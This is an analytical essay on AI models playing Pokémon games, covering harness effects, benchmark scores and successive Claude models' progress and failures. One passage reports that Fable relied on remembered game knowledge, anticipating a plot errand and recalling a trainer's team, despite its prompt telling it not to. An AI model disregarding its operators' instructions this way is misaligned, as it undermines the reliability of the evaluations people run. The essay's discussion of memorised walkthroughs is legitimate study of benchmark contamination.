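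The harness matters at least as much as the model. Without one, leading models made effectively no progress. General coding tools such as Claude Code, which wrap the same models in a harness for programming, lost track of how far they had got, even with a map and a route-finder. Deepest's entry used Gemini 2.5 Flash but beat the newer Gemini 3 Flash running on the organisers' harness. Deepest's designers had written a guidebook for each milestone and supplied pictures of the buildings the agent had to find, though its route-finder could use only the ground the agent had already seen.

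The battle results separate the two effects more clearly. Gemma 3 1B, a very small open model, had an expected win rate against a random opponent of 29% without a harness and 53% with one. Gemini 3 Flash reached 71% without a harness, so giving Gemma the harness closed a little over half of the gap between the two models.

Karten and colleagues also found that model families tended to fail in different ways. GPT models stuck to bad plans for hours or days, much as o3 had in Oak's laboratory. Once false information entered their context, Claude models followed it for long periods, which seems to conflict with the friend's view that Claude was the best at dropping false beliefs. Neither account says how often these failures occurred, and the models were from different generations, so both may be right.

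Their description of the earlier streams is less reliable. They write that these systems had no explicit way to evaluate their decisions, and that self-reflection began with their own project. But *Research Notes* records that both the Claude and Gemini streams had critics in April 2025, three months before the competition opened.

The benchmark's main limitation, which its designers acknowledge, is that every score still measures a model and a harness together. A common harness makes the comparison fairer, but it may suit one model better than another, as the friend found even with the position of a screenshot. The race also ends at the first badge, before most of the long detours and forgotten errands that stopped Claude in Red.

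Continual Harness, a follow-up by Karten and others, is an attempt to avoid choosing between a bare harness and one that experts have tailored to the game. The system rewrites its own prompt, helpers, skills and memory during a single continuous game. According to the summary in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a harness built this way from scratch closed most of the gap with an expert-built one. But the small model Flash-Lite stalled below 20%, so a model apparently has to be fairly capable to build useful tools for itself.

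*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea beyond Pokémon. Its general harness manages memory and computation but leaves the strategy to the model, so that software failures do not count as model failures. The harness raised the score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzle games, from 30% to 95.5%.

The best models now score far higher on games than they did in 2025. In *SPEEDRUNBENCH*, Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues treat it as established that most recent frontier models can finish video games, and test how fast they can do it. In ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that Anthropic released in October, scored 2.82%.

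## Successive Claude models, from three badges to a finished game

Unlike the friend's tests, Hershey's stream allows a comparison between generations of one model. He ran each new Claude on a harness that stayed fairly plain, though he changed parts of it between runs.

### Better memory, no new badge

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said the model was far better than earlier models at using memory. Its example was a "Navigation Guide" that Opus 4 had written for itself while playing Pokémon, but the company didn't say how many badges the model had won. When a Wired reporter asked him in person, Hershey said it had won three, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Bradshaw relayed his answer on LessWrong. On the public stream, Opus 4 still hadn't won a fourth badge after about 380 hours and 54,000 actions.

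Hershey had given Opus 4 a single ready-made notes file, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet could create as many files as it liked, which usually hurt its play. Hershey told viewers that Opus 4 was so much better at keeping track of things that it got "more distressed" when it couldn't work something out. Opus 4 was well aware, Hershey said, when it had spent 100 steps on one problem, but noticing this did not get it unstuck.

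Some LessWrong readers suspected that poor vision was limiting Claude. Its score on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images, had risen from 70.4% to 75% with 3.7 Sonnet, which won two more badges than its predecessor, but rose only to 76.5% with Opus 4. Two data points are weak evidence, but the same suspicion came up again a year later.

Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 reached the same point in the story faster but got no further. For months, successive Claude models failed to get past Team Rocket's hideout and the gym of Erika, the fourth gym leader.

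### Opus 4.5 and its notes

Claude Opus 4.5 got past both in late 2025. In the December post, the friend describes much better vision. Opus 4.5 recognised doors, gyms and healing stations as soon as they came on screen, and easily picked out the balls on Oak's table. It also used its notes, and could usually repeat a route once it had written it down. Earlier Claudes wrote plenty of notes but read them so rarely that viewers speculated about whether Claude would look this time.

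The friend compares Claude to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories and gets through life by constantly writing notes. Claude's context window held roughly the last 15 minutes of play. For anything older it had only its notes, and one false line in them could delay it for days.

Claude's vision also got worse as it neared what it was looking for. At one spot in Team Rocket's hideout, the only way forward was over two floor arrows on the left, but Claude knew that the lift it wanted was somewhere to the right. It visited the spot dozens of times and noticed the arrows on fewer than five visits. After hours of searching, it mistook a grey wall for the lift, which it had correctly identified earlier. While looking for an open path near Erika's gym, it walked past the small tree it had to cut down, then noticed the tree minutes later, after it had given up on finding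 a path.

The friend suspects that the model's attention mechanism, which weighs the parts of its input against each other, filters out whatever seems irrelevant to the current goal. People do something similar when they watch a basketball game and miss a man in a gorilla suit walking across the court. The explanation is a guess based only on Claude's behaviour, but it accounts for the tree better than poor vision does.

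These failures account for much of the time Opus 4.5 lost.

| Obstacle | Steps | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mt. Moon | about 1,000 | Claude crossed it with little trouble |
| Outside Erika's gym | about 8,000 | It circled the top of the gym for four days and tried to cut through the roof |
| Team Rocket's hideout and other tasks | over 13,000 | It spent 9,000 of these missing the arrows on its left |
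| Silph Co. | just over 50,000 | It ignored a key lying on the floor |
| Safari Zone | about 8,000 | It searched methodically but left behind an item it would need |
| Cinnabar Mansion | 112,000 | It could not work out how the switches affected the barriers |

In Silph Co., an office tower with many floors, Opus 4.5 needed the Card Key, which lies on the ground, but it was convinced that items on the ground were worthless. It mostly failed to see the key, although the harness put a small text label there, and when it did see the key, it often mistook it for an irrelevant bystander. After weeks, it picked up the key for no reason the friend could identify. In the mansion, it kept writing incorrect notes about the switches, and the friend likens its eventual success to monkeys typing Shakespeare. The two buildings took about 162,000 of the roughly 230,000 steps Opus 4.5 had played by early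 2026.

The friend's other main complaint was that Claude fixed on its short-term goal and never tried to do two things at once, just as 3.7 Sonnet had failed to combine training with exploring. In the Safari Zone, Claude collected Surf, the technique for crossing water, but left behind a nearby set of gold teeth. It could have traded the teeth for Strength, a technique for moving boulders that it had already mentioned. It couldn't solve Victory Road without Strength, so it had to go back, though its notes helped it get there quickly.

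### Two attempts at Victory Road

Opus 4.5 reached Victory Road with all eight badges but could not find the switches for the boulders there. Two weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and Hershey restarted the game. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, compared with around 200,000 for Opus 4.5.

Its notes were far better organised than those of early Claudes. Qingze Hu's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026) cites Anthropic's comparison of two models after 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not got beyond the second town and had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files sorted into folders, including a file that listed lessons from its own failures.

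None of that got it through Victory Road, where it stayed for months. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every square it could, but later puzzles had more squares to try, and it began to doubt that there was a switch at all.

Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, after about 325 hours, or 12.5 times the human benchmark. In the May post, the friend calls it smarter than Opus 4.6, but not by a big leap, and attributes the win to an accumulation of small improvements. Opus 4.7 could dodge trainers it saw on screen, whereas Opus 4.5 had treated their challenges as practically random. A commenter says Opus 4.7 lost a close match to the Champion and remembered to buy healing items before trying again.

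### Was it eyesight?

The friend thinks Opus 4.7 finished the game because of its better vision. It could see the switches in Victory Road without needing the zoom tool that Hershey had added, presumably for that purpose.

A commenter who had watched Opus 4.6 disagreed. The commenter said Opus 4.6 could see that the switch looked different from the floor around it, but usually dismissed it as an item or decoration. Sometimes it suspected a switch and pushed the boulder there on purpose. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with the next puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its memory. The commenter blamed reasoning, strategy and visual memory more than sight, because a player looking for somewhere to push a boulder should start with the one square that looks different.

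Hershey's changes to the harness complicate the question, since some gave Claude more help and others took help away:

- For Opus 4.5, he added support for Surf, labelled the hideout's floor arrows as obstructions, and made the harness wait for the character to stop spinning before it took a picture. The last two changes made the hideout easier. He also removed a number of tailored prompts.
- By the time of Opus 4.7, he had removed the critic, some hints for interpreting the screen and some general advice. He had also lifted limits on memory files and button presses that were there to prevent mistakes.
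- For Opus 4.7, he added the zoom tool and another for storing screenshots as a visual reference. Claude could also queue longer sequences of presses, and press the A button several times in one step during menus and dialogue.

The longer sequences make step counts a poor measure of the gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. One commenter suspected that Opus 4.7 needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, but accepted that finishing the game was a clear improvement. Another thought the repeated A presses mattered more than the zoom tool, because they let Claude escape random battles in fewer steps and keep more of its context window for the puzzles.

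Opus 4.7 was also lucky not to have the move Dig, which takes the player straight out of a cave and resets the boulder puzzles. Earlier Claudes had often used it when they were confused. Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches Dig when its team was full of Pokémon that couldn't learn it, and later threw the item away to make room. One viewer thought Dig would only have wasted time, since Opus 4.7 kept good notes on the puzzles and solved each one several times.

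Luck and extra presses may well have made Opus 4.7 faster, but they less convincingly explain why it finished, because Opus 4.6 had months in the same cave. The commenter's account of the switch is harder to dismiss. If it is right, Opus 4.6 had much the same trouble with the switch as Opus 4.5 had with the Card Key, which Opus 4.5 sometimes saw and still ignored. "Better vision" would then include recognising what an object is for, which is partly reasoning. Starting Opus 4.6 at the entrance to Victory Road with the newer harness would help settle this. Two readers asked whether anyone had tried the older models that way. The reply was that nobody knew for certain how those models would do, and that Pokémon takes too long and costs too much to be a rigorous benchmark.

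### Fable and the remake

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and announced that the model had beaten FireRed with "a minimal, vision-only harness". Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with extra tools. Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of steps or the number of attempts.

Bradshaw reported a time of just over 50 hours, an hour less than GPT-5.5 had needed with a heavy harness. Bradshaw put the average person's time at about 30 hours. But there was no full recording, only two short edited videos, one of which soon disappeared. Bradshaw also saw some reason, for the first time, to suspect that earlier runs were in the training data, though there was too little information to be confident either way.

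Hu tried to reproduce the result in July, using a Chinese fan translation of FireRed. Each turn, Hu's harness gave Fable one screenshot and its own notes, and the game kept running while the model thought. Fable won its first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40, and had reached the next road when the run ended at Hu's limit of 2,000 turns. Hu later estimated that the run covered about a tenth of the main story in six and three-quarter hours. At that pace the whole game would take about 67 hours, so Bradshaw's figure is believable, although this was a single run and the hardest mazes come later.

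Hu then read Fable's reasoning. At turn 78, Fable had written in its notes that it would have to collect Oak's Parcel from a shop in the next city. The game did not mention the parcel for another 141 turns. Later Fable identified a minor trainer by his opening line about shorts and tried to recall which Pokémon he used. The prompt had told it not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games.

### Had it memorised the map?

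In the May post, the friend also worries about memorised walkthroughs, because later Claudes mentioned the order of the plot, the rough location of dungeon exits and the floor of Silph Co. where a key lies. But the friend still thinks the progress comes mainly from raw ability, because the models seem to know almost nothing about how to solve individual puzzles.

Knowing the route is not enough to finish the game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already name the gym leaders in order, and four more models got no further than it did. But a walkthrough supplies much of the long-range plan, and Bradshaw and the friend had hoped the game would test planning.

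Hu has since run Fable on other games to see how much the memory helps. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (2026) describes a run on another well-documented game. *The Brave Wanderer* (2026) describes a run on a fan-made game in which the player is a Team Rocket recruit. Hu believes the training data contained essentially no guide to that game.

| Game | Turns | Cost | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
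| FireRed | 2,000 | $73.50 | First badge at turn 1,785 |
| Crystal | 763 | not given | Never crossed the first route |
| Sapphire | 2,000 | $93.87 | First badge at about turn 1,110, then as far as the second gym leader |
| Team Rocket fan game | 2,000 | $113.44 | What a person would cover in 40 to 60 minutes |

In Sapphire, Fable again wrote out events before they happened. Throughout its notes, it called the game Ruby, the companion version. Hu attributes the faster first badge to fuller notes and longer button sequences, having loosened the instructions on both. The badge took 38% fewer turns than in FireRed but only about 21% fewer presses, estimated from the average number of presses per turn in each run. This supports the warning about step counts on Claude's stream.

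Fable did much worse in the fan game. It covered about a third as much ground as in FireRed, measured in human playing time, and used the word "blocked" 905 times in its writing, up from 264. It walked past a healing station and did not make the connection when a quest later sent it to the same building. It still updated its notes as regularly as before. Hu concludes that Fable can execute when it has knowledge of the game but wanders when it doesn't.

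That goes a little too far. Hu admits that the fan game has harder mazes than the start of FireRed, so memory cannot account for the whole gap. The fan game also opens in a building taken from FireRed, which Fable recognised, so its map was not wholly new to Fable. The Crystal run is even weaker evidence. Hu blames Fable's vaguer memory of that game, but Fable knew which town to head for and failed to find a way past some ledges, a problem that a written walkthrough would have helped little with. Hu plans to rearrange FireRed's own map, which would be a fairer test because the rest of the game would stay the same.

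### Failing upwards

Another objection is that Pokémon's structure removes the need for long-term planning. A LessWrong commenter argued that players can't lose a badge or undo a victory over a gym leader, and that the game has no dead ends, so a player with a reasonable chance of blundering through each obstacle will "fail upwards" to the end. On this view, the game tests whether a model can solve a series of separate problems, but provides little evidence of whether it can break a long task into the right problems by itself.

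Opus 4.5's run fits this description well. It found the Card Key after weeks of wandering and got through the mansion after 112,000 steps, with no risk of losing a badge in the meantime. Leaving the gold teeth behind was a failure of planning, but it could go back for them. In many jobs that mistake would have been permanent. Hu similarly argues that random collisions will eventually finish such a game, which would prove "patience, not intelligence".

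But some runs stayed stuck for months, so not every player advances by accident. The Claudes before Opus 4.5 did not get through the hideout that way, and Opus 4.6 did not get through Victory Road that way. The game also preserves only some kinds of progress, since Claude could delete a useful note, or use Dig and reset a half-solved cave. The commenter could fairly answer that these models had too small a chance of passing one obstacle, which the argument allows for. The objection is therefore strong against treating a finished game as proof of long-term planning, but weaker against comparisons of speed. A model that finishes in 50 hours cannot be relying mainly on accidents, though it may be relying on a walkthrough.

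### Bradshaw's view of AI's pace by 2026

In *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, Bradshaw doubted that AGI would come soon without a new paradigm. In the introduction to the December 2025 post, Bradshaw accepted that Opus 4.5 might be a substantial advance but called its progress "hardly AGI-heralding". In the May 2026 post, the friend, rather than Bradshaw, jokes about having to revise an expectation of slow progress because of Claude.

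Bradshaw's change of tone is clearest in short posts on other subjects. In one, Bradshaw describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, as "seemingly at hand", and gives 80% odds that rival visions of humanity's future with superintelligence will be a major topic in the 2028 US presidential primaries. In another, from 2026, Bradshaw describes reviewing colleagues' code mostly by choosing among problems an AI has found, and wonders whether written review comments still make sense.

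Bradshaw does not attribute this change to Pokémon. On the remake, Fable came close to the fast, cheap progress that Bradshaw had wanted to see before giving up scepticism about near-term AGI. But in the update on the run, Bradshaw gives the times and the doubts about training data and does not revisit the forecast.
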